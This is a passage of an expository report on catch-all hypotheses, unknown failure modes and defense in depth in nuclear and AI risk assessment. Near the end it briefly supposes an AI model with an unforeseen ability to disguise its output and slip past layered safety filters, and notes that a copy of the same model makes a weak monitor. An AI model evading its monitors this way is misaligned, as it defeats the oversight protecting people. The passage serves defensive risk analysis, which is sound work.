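Dennis Lindley considered the whole issue a red herring. He said that a result only gives the probabilities if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that if somebody thinks of a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, we add it. Another participant, Bartlett, pointed out that the new hypothesis would have a probability of zero one day and more than zero the next. Lindley answered that other hypotheses have some probability ε, and that the results apply to the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard remarked that this ε could be anything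 up to 1, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance." Mathematicians usually reserve ε for very small quantities.

Barnard also argued that such results cannot be compared with one another. Suppose we conclude that one penny has a one-third chance of being fair, given one list of alternatives, and that another has the same chance, given a different list. Lindley would have bet on both at the same odds. Barnard replied that this makes sense only if we know both lists are complete. I. J. Good, of the Good-Turing estimate, suggested a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition turns out to be false.

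This matters for AI because a developer cannot call off a release, as it could a conditional bet, if the AI system causes harm through a capability that was not on the list. Two developers who each report a 1% risk may also have very different total risks if one considered five dangerous capabilities and the other fifty. Lindley's position is consistent, but it requires readers to remember the condition. Egon Pearson, also in the discussion, suggested that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional but forget this by the time they reach the answer.

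### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a reason to think that "something else" is often quite probable. Scientists frequently settled on a theory by ruling out every rival they could think of, and later scientists took seriously, or even preferred, alternatives that the earlier scientists had never thought of. Stanford infers that today's theories about the most fundamental parts of nature probably have equally plausible rivals that nobody has thought of.

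Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, puts this argument in Bayesian terms. Let b be the probability of the best theory and c the probability of the catch-all. If the evidence rules out all the other listed theories and does not count against the catch-all, the probability of the best theory rises to at most

b / (b + c)

If at least one unconceived theory is as plausible as the best theory, the catch-all is at least as probable as the best theory, whose probability therefore cannot exceed about one half. For example, if the best theory and the catch-all both start at 20%, ruling out the theories that share the other 60% leaves each at 50%. With three equally plausible unconceived rivals, the limit would be one quarter. Further evidence is unlikely to help, because it is hard to see what could count against a theory that nobody has stated.

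Ruhmkorff does not accept Stanford's conclusion. The historical cases show that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, but they don't show that alternatives exist now. If people cannot tell when they have considered every plausible theory, they also cannot tell which fields have the problem. Evidence against unconceived rivals could also build up over generations if a theory remained stable while scientists tried hard to replace it. Until then, Ruhmkorff tentatively allows scientists to be more optimistic or more pessimistic about the catch-all, as they see fit.

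In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom offers a version of this argument that does not rely on a trend continuing. Rowbottom asks anyone who is confident in a theory why they would still be confident if they knew all the alternatives. If they have no answer, they know only how the theory compares with its listed rivals.

A developer who declares a system safe after ruling out each danger on a list also reasons by elimination, so Rowbottom's question applies. But the limit of one half does not apply, because rival theories exclude one another, while an AI system can have any number of dangerous capabilities, or none. Even if we had a strong reason to believe that testers had missed some capability, we could not conclude that it is as dangerous as the ones they tested for.

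### Updating after thinking of something new

*Awareness growth* means thinking of a possibility for the first time. In *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) explains why it is a problem for ordinary Bayesian methods. If the probabilities of the listed hypotheses already add up to 1, a new hypothesis has to start at zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies this starting value by other numbers, so no evidence can raise it. For example, physicists who had divided all their confidence among 19th-century theories could never have come to believe in general relativity.

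A catch-all solves this by holding some probability in reserve. Suppose hypothesis A has a probability of 0.60, B has 0.30 and the catch-all has 0.10, and then somebody proposes C. The simplest response, which the philosopher John Earman described as "shaving off", is to give C part of the reserve. If C gets 0.04, the catch-all drops to 0.06, and A and B stay the same. But C cannot start above 0.10, however convincing it is, and the limit is even lower for later hypotheses. If each new hypothesis gets 40% of what is left, the next one starts at 0.024 and the one after that at about 0.014.

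Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, also split the new hypothesis off from the catch-all, but they give the catch-all no definite value. A and B have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 relative to the list. When C appears, the analyst decides how probable it is relative to the longer list and scales down the probabilities of A and B by the same factor.

| Hypothesis | Reserve of 0.10: before | Reserve of 0.10: after shaving off | Undefined reserve: before | Undefined reserve: after |
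|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| C | not on the list | 0.04 | not on the list | 0.40 |
| Catch-all | 0.10 | 0.06 | no number | no number |

A remains twice as probable as B under both methods, but only a fixed reserve limits how probable C can be. If A and B keep their proportions, C can make up 40% of the longer list only if the initial reserve was at least 0.40. An analyst who reserved 0.10 and now thinks C deserves 40% should conclude that the reserve was too low.

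Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella and finds that all five are positive. The inspector had considered only a careful kitchen, where 1% of dishes are infected, and a careless one, where 20% are. Even in a careless kitchen, five positives in a row would happen only once in 3,125 cases, so the inspector begins to suspect that the test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If this explanation starts out as probable as the careless kitchen, it ends up 3,125 times as probable. If it starts at 0.04 and the careless kitchen at 0.45, it still ends up almost 280 times as probable. The size of the reserve therefore matters most when evidence is scarce, as it usually is for a dangerous capability that has not yet caused harm.

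Leaving the reserve undefined makes every probability conditional on the true hypothesis being on the list, a drawback that Wenmackers and Romeijn accept. This is tolerable for scientists choosing between theories, but a developer who wants the total risk would get only the known risk.

Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that a new hypothesis should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones, also has exceptions, as Romanovskiy argues. Suppose a company thinks an insider is twice as likely as an outsider to have leaked its data. Someone then points out that an AI agent could have guessed the password overnight. This gives outsiders another way in, so the company should raise the probability of an outsider relative to an insider. New AI capabilities will often have this effect, because a skill that nobody had considered may make some of the listed attacks much easier and leave others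 unchanged.

### A defense of the catch-all

De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), argues that a catch-all can have an ordinary probability. Critics argue that any such probability would be arbitrary, because nobody knows what a catch-all contains and so nobody can tell how the evidence bears on it. De Canson replies that we can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to describe it.

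In de Canson's example, a friend gives you a wrapped book, and you can think of only two kinds of book, novels and poetry collections. If you know that your friend loves experimental literature, you have good reason to think the book is probably something else. Likewise, physicists who know how many earlier theories failed may reasonably expect the correct theory to be one nobody has proposed yet. Ordinary hypotheses can be harder to judge than the catch-all. If your friend has never mentioned novels or poems, you may have no idea which of the two is more likely, yet still be fairly sure the book is neither.

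De Canson adds that standard probability theory requires a probability for the catch-all anyway. Anyone who gives a probability to "a novel or poetry" has also given one to "neither", because the two must add up to 1. When you later learn that short stories exist, you split "neither" into "short stories" and "something else", just as you might split poetry into verse and prose poems. De Canson therefore sees awareness growth as learning to make finer distinctions among possibilities that were already there.

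This is a good answer to the claim that a catch-all can never have a probability. But AI analysts may not know anything as useful as a friend's taste in books. Records of past surprises might help, as might knowledge of how a developer trained its system, but both are much weaker guides. De Canson accepts that some propositions are harder to judge than others, and suggests considering a range of probabilities when a catch-all is hard to judge.

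### Unknown causes of a known kind of failure

Barnard's objection was about hypotheses that might explain some data, whereas risk analysts ask which causes might produce a kind of harm they have already defined. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) considers critics of the Reactor Safety Study who would never trust a finite list of accident scenarios. It suggests adding an "other" category to the list and asking what evidence bears on its probability. One piece of evidence is always available, namely that no scenario in this category has happened yet.

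Nobody can say how a penny behaves given "something else", so that hypothesis lacks a likelihood, as Barnard found. Unknown causes of core melts do have one, because analysts define them by their outcome, as in the "unknown causes" box of Everett and Dezfuli's fault tree. If unknown causes melt a core with probability r in any one year of reactor operation, the chance of n years without such an accident is (1 − r)ⁿ, whatever the mechanism.

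Suppose r is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and we consider both equally probable. The probability of three hundred years without an accident from unknown causes is 4.9% at the higher rate and 74% at the lower one. After such a record, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 6%, and the average rate falls from 1 in 180 to about 1 in 640.

Kaplan and Garrick note that if a scenario of the "other" kind had occurred, they would already have moved it onto the list. This weakens their evidence, because an analyst who always moves such scenarios will find no past accidents under "other", however many surprises there have been. The record is informative only if analysts fix the list in advance and then count the accidents it did not include.

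Whether Barnard's objection applies to AI depends on the type of evidence. It doesn't apply to a long record of harmless use, but it applies in full to test scores, which make up most of the evidence about a new system. Nobody can say how likely a system is to score 60% on Cybench if it has a dangerous capability that nobody has described.

Kaplan and Garrick's method also needs a prior, such as the 50% in the example. Statisticians can avoid choosing one by accepting a range as the answer. Coolen (2011), in *Nonparametric predictive inference in reliability and risk*, describes a method that gives each event a lower and an upper probability. The lower probability reflects the evidence for the event and the upper is 1 minus the evidence against it, so a range from 0 to 1 means complete ignorance.

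The method assumes only that future trials resemble past ones. If n past trials and the next one are ranked by how close they come to failure, the next one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. If none of the past trials failed, the next one can fail only if it ranks worst, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). After 999 trials without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is therefore between 0 and 1/1,000. By the same reasoning, the probability of at least one failure in the next m trials is between 0 and m/(n + m).

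Coolen (2007) applies this approach to failures of a new kind in *Non-parametric prediction of unobserved failure modes*. The lower probability is always zero, because data are never strong evidence that further kinds of failure must exist, so only the upper probability is informative. In *Unobserved, re-defined, unknown or removed failure modes in competing risks*, Coolen-Maturi and Coolen also consider kinds of failure that nobody has defined.

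### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a similar pair of numbers for expert opinion about AI catastrophes. They come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

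Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two faces definitely lack one. The three faces you haven't seen account for the difference. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

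Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet [C, N, I]. For an AI catastrophe, C is the expert's certainty that it will happen, N is the certainty that it will not, and I is the remaining ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

In one study that Lohn cites, a group concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, and a group of skeptics put it at 0.001. The table shows two triplets that fit the concerned group's figure and one that fits the skeptics'.

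| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and considers a catastrophe fairly unlikely. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell these experts apart, though more research might change the second expert's mind completely but hardly change the first's. Lohn also shows that the concerned and skeptical groups could have the same belief in a catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. To find out, policymakers would also have to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

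The same notation can describe a search for a dangerous capability. Suppose testers find nothing using a search that would detect the capability 30% of the time if it were present. Treating the search like a witness who is 30% reliable gives [0, 0.3, 0.7]. There is no evidence that the system has the capability, but the plausibility that it does is still 70%. If the search would detect the capability 90% of the time, the plausibility falls to 10%. Neither result requires a prior, and both show how much uncertainty remains after the search.

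The conversion to a single probability is less convincing. For [0, 0.3, 0.7], Lohn's formula gives 0%, as if a weak search had proved that the capability is absent. Another natural conversion divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives 35%. It also turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into about 50%, where Lohn's formula gives 25%. When a triplet is mostly ignorance, the single probability depends mainly on which conversion rule is chosen.

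### Combining sources that disagree

Combining triplets from different experts requires a rule, and Lohn gives an example in which the choice of rule matters a great deal. One expert is 15% certain that a catastrophe will happen and 85% certain that it won't. A second, independent expert is 20% certain that it will and 80% certain that it won't. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying the matching parts gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on none, which leaves 0.29 as conflict.

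*Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] and the plausibility of a catastrophe is 32%. *Dempster's rule* removes the conflict and divides the other parts by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0] and a plausibility of about 4%. If the experts had meant the rest of their assessments as ignorance, both rules would give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. So a decision-maker who knows only that the experts said "15%" and "20%" could get any of three very different answers.

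Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. Suppose two experts investigate which skill made an AI-enabled attack possible. One assigns 99% to coding and 1% to negotiation. The other assigns 99% to impersonation and 1% to negotiation. Negotiation is the only skill both consider possible, and multiplying their weights for it gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Dempster's rule discards everything else as conflict, which makes negotiation certain even though both experts considered it very unlikely. Yager's rule instead gives negotiation a belief of 1 in 10,000 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which is much more sensible but tells the investigators very little.

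Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. In another of Lohn's examples, an analyst considers the same two experts only 30% reliable. This lowers their beliefs in a catastrophe to 0.045 and 0.06 and turns 70% of each assessment into ignorance. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 0.078, which is higher than either expert's own. If the experts reached their views by reading the same articles, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which works somewhat like averaging and gives a belief of 0.052. AI safety experts read many of the same papers and look at the same benchmark scores, so a rule that assumes independent evidence will often overstate how much they know together.

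Plausibility is also not always an upper limit on probability, as Lohn acknowledges. Suppose a developer has strong reasons to put the probability that a system has a certain dangerous capability at 90%. A search that would find the capability 90% of the time if it were there then finds nothing. The search alone gives a plausibility of 10%, but Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 47%. Dempster's rule also gives 47% if the developer enters the earlier evidence as a separate triplet, [0.9, 0.1, 0].

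### Ranges too wide to decide anything

A range of probabilities can support a decision if the whole range is on one side of the acceptable limit. If a developer accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure on the next trial, Coolen's method shows that 999 trials without a failure are enough. But AI developers have to consider far more than one trial. If the system will then perform a million tasks, the method puts the probability of at least one failure between 0 and 99.9%.

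Ranges of prior probabilities have a related problem. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about whether a system has a capability and allows every prior from 0 to 100%. A search that would find the capability 90% of the time if the system had it then finds nothing. Bayes' theorem leaves a prior of 0 at 0 and a prior of 100% at 100%, so the range is still 0 to 100%, as it would be after any imperfect search that found nothing. If the analyst instead allows priors from 1% to 50%, the search narrows the range to between 0.1% and 9%, but the analyst has to justify those starting limits.

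Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. Analysts have had more practice with probabilities and may judge them more accurately. Catastrophes are too rare to test which method does better. Lohn mainly argues that the extra numbers help people understand and communicate risk.

Ranges help less when somebody has to act. After the weak search, the range for the dangerous capability runs from 0 to 70%. A developer with a limit of 1% will release the system if it looks only at the lower end, but not if it looks only at the upper end. It could compromise by giving the upper end a weight of 10% and the lower end a weight of 90%. The result is 7%, almost exactly what Bayes' theorem gives for the same search with a prior of 10%.

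## Covering the remainder with safety margins instead of a number

A developer who cannot narrow the range for a dangerous capability can still protect people against it. Engineers have long worked this way. A reactor's containment building, for example, is meant to hold in radioactive material whatever caused the core to melt. On this view, a risk model should cover the causes analysts know how to analyze, and protection outside the model should cover the rest.

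The NRC follows this approach when the owner of a nuclear plant asks to change its design or operation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how owners and NRC staff should handle completeness uncertainty. It treats known omissions differently from unrecognized ones.

### Screening and bounding known omissions

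Analysts may leave a source of risk out of a plant's model because they lack the resources to include it, because they expect it to add little risk, or because no agreed method exists, as with the effects of aging equipment. Some plants have no model of earthquakes or of accidents during shutdown. The owner can extend the model, narrow the proposed change so that the omission doesn't matter, or show that the omission is too small to affect the decision. For example, if the model leaves out fires, the owner can avoid changing any equipment that limits fire damage.

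Screening means showing that an omitted risk is too small to matter. This sometimes requires no numbers. For example, an avalanche cannot hit an industrial plant in the middle of a desert. Otherwise, analysts can use a *bounding analysis*, which combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible frequency. For fires in one room, they might assume that nothing puts the fire out and that every fire destroys all the equipment in the room. If even these assumptions hardly change the total risk, they don't need a detailed fire model.

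Drouin and colleagues also give numerical criteria. Under one of them, analysts can leave out an event that could start an accident if it meets three conditions. It must occur, on average, less than once in a million reactor-years. Its frequency must be less than 10% of the frequency of core damage from the plant's internal events. And it must be unable to damage the core unless at least two sets of safety equipment also fail independently.

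Many small omissions can add up to a large one, so each accident sequence that analysts screen out should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its type of hazard, and all of them together less than 5%. Twelve sequences that contribute 0.9% each would meet the first limit but exceed the second, because they total 10.8%. Murray and colleagues set no such limit when they chose a few AI misuse scenarios from 560 combinations. If they had kept ten, and each of the other 550 carried a thousandth of those ten's combined risk, the omitted scenarios would add 55% to the estimate.

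Omissions can also matter in combination. In *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) point out that separate analyses of earthquakes, wind and floods may miss how these hazards make each other worse.

AI modelers could set an upper bound on the risk from some named gaps. The ransomware model has no good indicator for negotiation skill, but the share of victims who pay cannot exceed 100%. At the baseline of 128 successful attacks a year and an average ransom of $550,000, raising that share from 30% to 100% adds about $49 million to the yearly damage of $102 million. If that wouldn't change the decision, a better test of negotiation is unnecessary. A full bound would also need a ceiling on the ransom, which a skilled negotiator might push up. For other gaps, the bound may be too high to be useful. If we assume that an AI system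 gives beginners perfect laboratory guidance, the estimated risk of a biological attack may exceed any reasonable limit, and the developer then has to measure the gap or protect against it.

A bounding analysis covers only outcomes that somebody has considered. Drouin and colleagues define the worst credible outcome as one of the known possible outcomes, so a capability nobody has thought of could cause more harm than the bound allows.

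### Protection against unrecognized causes

Drouin and colleagues write that failure modes nobody has recognized "cannot be addressed analytically". They rely on defense in depth, safety margins and performance monitoring instead.

*Defense in depth* means having several layers of protection, so that people stay safe if one fails. According to *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), the idea began as a military strategy and has been part of nuclear safety since 1957. The report compares a ship with four fairly reliable engines to a ship with one very reliable engine. Suppose each of the four fails independently on one voyage in 100, while the single engine fails on one in 10,000. All four fail together only once in 100 million voyages, so the first ship is 10,000 times less likely to lose all power, and its designers don't need to know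 why an engine might fail.

The advantage disappears if one cause can stop every engine. If contaminated fuel stops them all once in 10,000 voyages, the four-engine ship is no safer than the other. Using different types of engine reduces this risk. Digital control systems have a similar problem, because copies of the same program share its hidden defects. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) addresses such failures.

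A *safety margin* is how much more a part can withstand than it has to. Regulators often create one by setting a cautious limit. In an example from the NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017), engineers treat a battery as empty once it reaches a regulatory limit, even though it could probably supply power for longer. The spare capacity helps in an emergency whether or not anyone foresaw the cause.

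*Performance monitoring* means checking, after a change, that equipment still works as well as the analysis assumed. Drouin and colleagues want owners to measure something quantifiable, set realistic criteria and be able to detect a decline in time. For example, owners may relax the special quality requirements for some equipment, but no agreed model predicts how much more often it will fail. So they assume that failures will rise by a certain factor, show that this would have little effect on risk, and monitor the equipment to check that the increase stays within that factor. A guess is acceptable here because failures are frequent enough for data to correct it.

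### How a decision weighs margins beside the calculated risk

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) sets out five principles for changes to a plant. A change should comply with the regulations or have an exemption, preserve defense in depth, maintain sufficient safety margins, increase risk only slightly if at all, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. A low calculated risk satisfies only one of these principles. The NRC calls decisions made this way "risk-informed" to distinguish them from "risk-based" decisions, which depend only on the numerical result.

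No formula combines the five principles, but the calculated risk affects how closely NRC staff examine a proposal. Drouin and colleagues describe four levels of review.

| Calculated risk | Typical review |
|---|---|
| Below the limit by a factor of about ten or more | Lightest review; generally no audit of the risk model |
| Within a factor of about ten of the limit, but clearly below it | Closer look at the findings of outside reviewers; audit unlikely |
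| Slightly below or above the limit | Extra protective measures expected; audit likely |
| Well above the limit | Usually rejected, unless the change lowers the plant's overall risk |

Defense in depth has no comparable scale. The draft of the 2018 guide listed seven "factors" for evaluating it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, preferred the word "considerations" and noted that the NRC's commissioners had decided against formal criteria for how much defense in depth is enough. The NRC agreed to change the word. Without such criteria, experienced reviewers can disagree about whether a plant needs another layer, and no calculation will resolve their disagreement.

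### Why regulators rely on barriers

One reason not to put a number on unknown causes is that an owner could use it to justify removing a real barrier. Suppose the limit for releases of radioactive material is one in 10,000 years, and known causes would produce one in 100,000 years without a certain barrier. The barrier stops nine out of ten releases, whatever their cause. The owner guesses that unknown causes are four times as frequent as known ones, calculates a total of one release in 20,000 years without the barrier, and removes it. If unknown causes are really 20 times as frequent as known ones, there will be a release about once in 4,800 years, more than twice the limit. The barrier would have kept releases to about one in 48,000 years.

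Under the NRC's principles, the owner would have to show that removing the barrier preserved defense in depth, even if the calculated risk was low. That requirement would be harder to defend if the calculation already appeared to include unknown causes. Owners have an incentive to make this argument, because barriers cost money and the NRC's policy since 1995 has been to use PRA to reduce unnecessary conservatism.

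Very cautious estimates can also distort the rest of the analysis. Drouin and colleagues warn that such estimates exaggerate the importance of some events and may hide the most important ones. A large guess for unknown causes could do this by making every improvement to the known parts look trivial.

The main argument for layers is that they can work against causes nobody foresaw. An NRC review of definitions says defense in depth is meant to compensate for uncertainty, including a recognized lack of knowledge about how reactors behave. An NRC (1999) vote record lists caution, summed up in the question "what if we are wrong", among the main strengths of the traditional approach. The approach's main weakness is that it cannot quantify how much each system or operator action matters for risk, so a regulator who uses only this approach cannot easily tell whether a fifth barrier is worth its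 cost.

The NRC does use numbers for a few small parts of the remainder. If an accident requires three human errors, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, multiplying them gives 1 in a billion. Drouin and colleagues suggest a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for such combinations, because the errors may be related in ways the model omits, for example if an operator falls ill during the accident. This raises the estimate by a factor of 10,000. The minimum is effectively a catch-all term, but owners still have to meet the other four principles.

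### Aven's case for taking probability out of the definition of risk

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, thinks the problem begins with the definition of risk. *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2010) defines risk as events, their consequences, and the uncertainty about both. Aven and Renn (2009) similarly define it as the severity of an activity's consequences for something people value, and the uncertainty about those consequences. Probability is one way to describe the uncertainty under these definitions, so an AI system that may have a capability nobody has described poses a risk even if nobody can say how probable that capability is.

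Aven's main reason is that every judged probability depends on the assessor's background knowledge. Such a probability is written P(A | K), where A is the event and K is the knowledge. In *representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven accepts that people can always assign one, unlike the critics of catch-all hypotheses, but wants them to report the strength of K as well. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a figure is based on years of crime statistics or on no past cases at all. Lohn objects to a bare "25%" for the same reason.

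In Aven's slides, food counts as safe only if the probabilities of bad outcomes are small enough and the knowledge behind those probabilities is strong enough. An AI system whose risk was estimated as low from two benchmarks would probably fail the second condition. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) also question whether probabilities can properly reflect what people know about rare, catastrophic events.

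Norway's petroleum safety regulator used to define risk by consequences and probability and now defines it by consequences and the associated uncertainty, according to a chapter by Aven and Roger Flage in *Knowledge in Risk Assessment and Management* (Aven and Zio, 2018). They acknowledge that many practitioners struggle to see the difference and that some worry about assessments becoming more complicated. Another chapter argues that completeness uncertainty is essentially a form of model uncertainty, so it would not need the separate category that the NRC gives it.

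Reporting the strength of knowledge would help readers of AI risk estimates, but it doesn't settle how strong that knowledge needs to be. Knowledge about the most serious AI risks is almost always weak, so a rule that demanded strong knowledge might block nearly every release. A weaker rule would need some way to compare poorly understood systems with one another.

### Whether decision-makers treat the remainder as zero

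Everett and Dezfuli, who developed NASA's method for unknown causes, reply that decision-makers who compare only the calculated figure with a limit treat any risk left out of the calculation as zero.

The NRC does not believe the remainder is zero. It considered a more generous policy but chose to allow only small increases in risk and to keep reactors at a "prudent margin" above the minimum level of protection. It did so because of uncertainty and because new safety issues keep emerging even though the industry is mature.

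Its review process nevertheless gives some support to the NASA paper. Leaving out a cause lowers the calculated risk, and a lower calculated risk leads to a lighter review, which may be less likely to find the missing cause.

How much this matters depends on how far the calculated risk is below the limit. Core melts later occurred at about four times the rate predicted by the 1975 reactor study. If today's models underestimate risk by as much, a plant whose calculated risk is a tenth of the limit would really be at 40% of the limit, so a light review would do little harm. Even NASA's highest margin ratio of 9 would only bring that plant up to the limit. But with the same fourfold error, a plant calculated to be at half the limit would really be at twice the limit, and an audit would still be unlikely.

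Barriers have a mixed record in nuclear accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the core partly melted in a way that the 1975 study had not properly covered, but the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. Chernobyl had no comparable building, and its fallout spread across Europe. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors, so protections that should have been separate failed together.

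The NRC course also describes a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaking boric acid corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. When workers discovered the damage in 2002, the acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel to a thin stainless steel lining, which was holding back the reactor's full pressure although it wasn't designed to. Spare strength prevented an accident, but inspections had missed the corrosion for years. Engineers at some plants had greatly underestimated corrosion from such leaks because they made wrong assumptions about the conditions.

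On this evidence, barriers can greatly reduce the harm from unforeseen causes, provided that one event cannot defeat them all. But barriers do not make a calculated frequency accurate, so comparing an incomplete figure with a limit can still mislead, as the NASA authors say.

### Equivalents for AI systems

AI developers can use independent layers of safeguards, release a system in stages, monitor it after release and be ready to withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends overlapping layers that include controls outside the AI model, such as restrictions on laboratory equipment and reagents. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order can stop an attack without knowing which AI capability made it possible. The report cautions that defense in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own because it focuses on preventing accidents. Attackers, unlike accidents, can adapt by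 studying the layers and looking for a way around them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would let through 1 in 1,000 if they failed independently. But if a model had an unforeseen ability to disguise its output that defeated all three filters in 1% of attacks, about 1.1% would get through, roughly eleven times as many.

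*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different AI safety techniques would fail for the same reasons. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, recommends that safeguards rely on partly separate observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component cannot defeat them all. By this standard, a second copy of the same AI model would be a weak monitor because it may miss the same things. The developer should also recheck the safeguards with each update, since a new capability could undermine them.

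In a *staged release*, a developer gives a system to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This works well for common faults, but a first stage without incidents is almost no evidence against rare, deliberate misuse. If a fault affects 1 user in 1,000, a first stage with 100,000 users should reveal about 100 cases. If only 1 user in 10 million is willing and able to exploit a dangerous capability, the same first stage has about a 1% chance of including such a person. A full release to a billion users would include about 100 of them.

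Monitoring has to lead to action quickly enough to prevent harm. *Towards Safe World Models* calls for alarms to reach a part of the system with the authority to intervene in the time available. Drouin and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear plants, where a guard posted to watch for fires helps if fires would grow slowly but is useless against a sudden high-energy electrical fault. Similarly, monitoring an AI might catch a fraud that builds up over weeks but might be too late to stop a single answer that gives an attacker the missing step for a weapon.

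Withdrawing a model stops further use only if the developer controls access to it, so it does not stop people who have downloaded the weights. It also cannot erase what users have already learned. If customers who depend on the model have no replacement, the developer will be under pressure to leave it running.

| Measure | Must someone notice the failure in time? | Must the failure be reversible? |
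|---|---|---|
| Layers that block harm automatically | No, if they also block harm from unforeseen causes | No |
| Layers that raise an alarm | Yes | No, if someone acts before the harm occurs |
| Staged release | Yes, before access expands | Early harm must be tolerable, and the developer must be able to stop the expansion |
| Monitoring after release | Yes | Yes, unless someone acts before serious harm occurs |
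| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes, for any harm already done; access must also be revocable |

Inspectors had years to find the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. A dangerous AI capability might cause a catastrophe soon after its first visible effect, and people who have never thought of the capability may not recognize the early signs. In that case, only layers of protection that block harm automatically would help, and the developer has to build them before release. How many it should build depends partly on how much danger it thinks its tests have missed.

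## Whether experts can judge what is missing from a list

A developer usually has to ask experts how much the list of known dangers leaves out before it can put a value on a catch-all term or decide how many safeguards a system needs. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment since the 1970s, usually by removing items from a list and testing whether people who never saw the full version account for the missing items.

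### A car that will not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein 2012, first published in 1978) used a fault tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein 1980) gives the figures. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

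Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students who saw a tree without the first three of these branches should have attributed the sum, about 46.8%, to "other", but they attributed 14.0%.

| Group | Branches missing | Share given to "other" | Share if the group had allowed for the missing branches |
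|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave the rest of the missing weight to the branches they could see. In the group that saw no starting, ignition or mischief branch, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

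The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing weight to "other", while students who saw the same tree moved only 16%. Some of this difference could be chance, because there were so few mechanics in each group. Still, the mechanics failed to account for more than half of what was missing from a short list of reasons why cars don't start.

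The last column of the table is based on the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not on repair records, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. The 7.8% that students gave to "other" in the full tree may itself have been too low.

A second study found the same result, and people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures from all causes combined to be less likely. An expert who estimates the total risk after reading a short list of dangers may therefore underestimate both the total and the share that comes from dangers not on the list.

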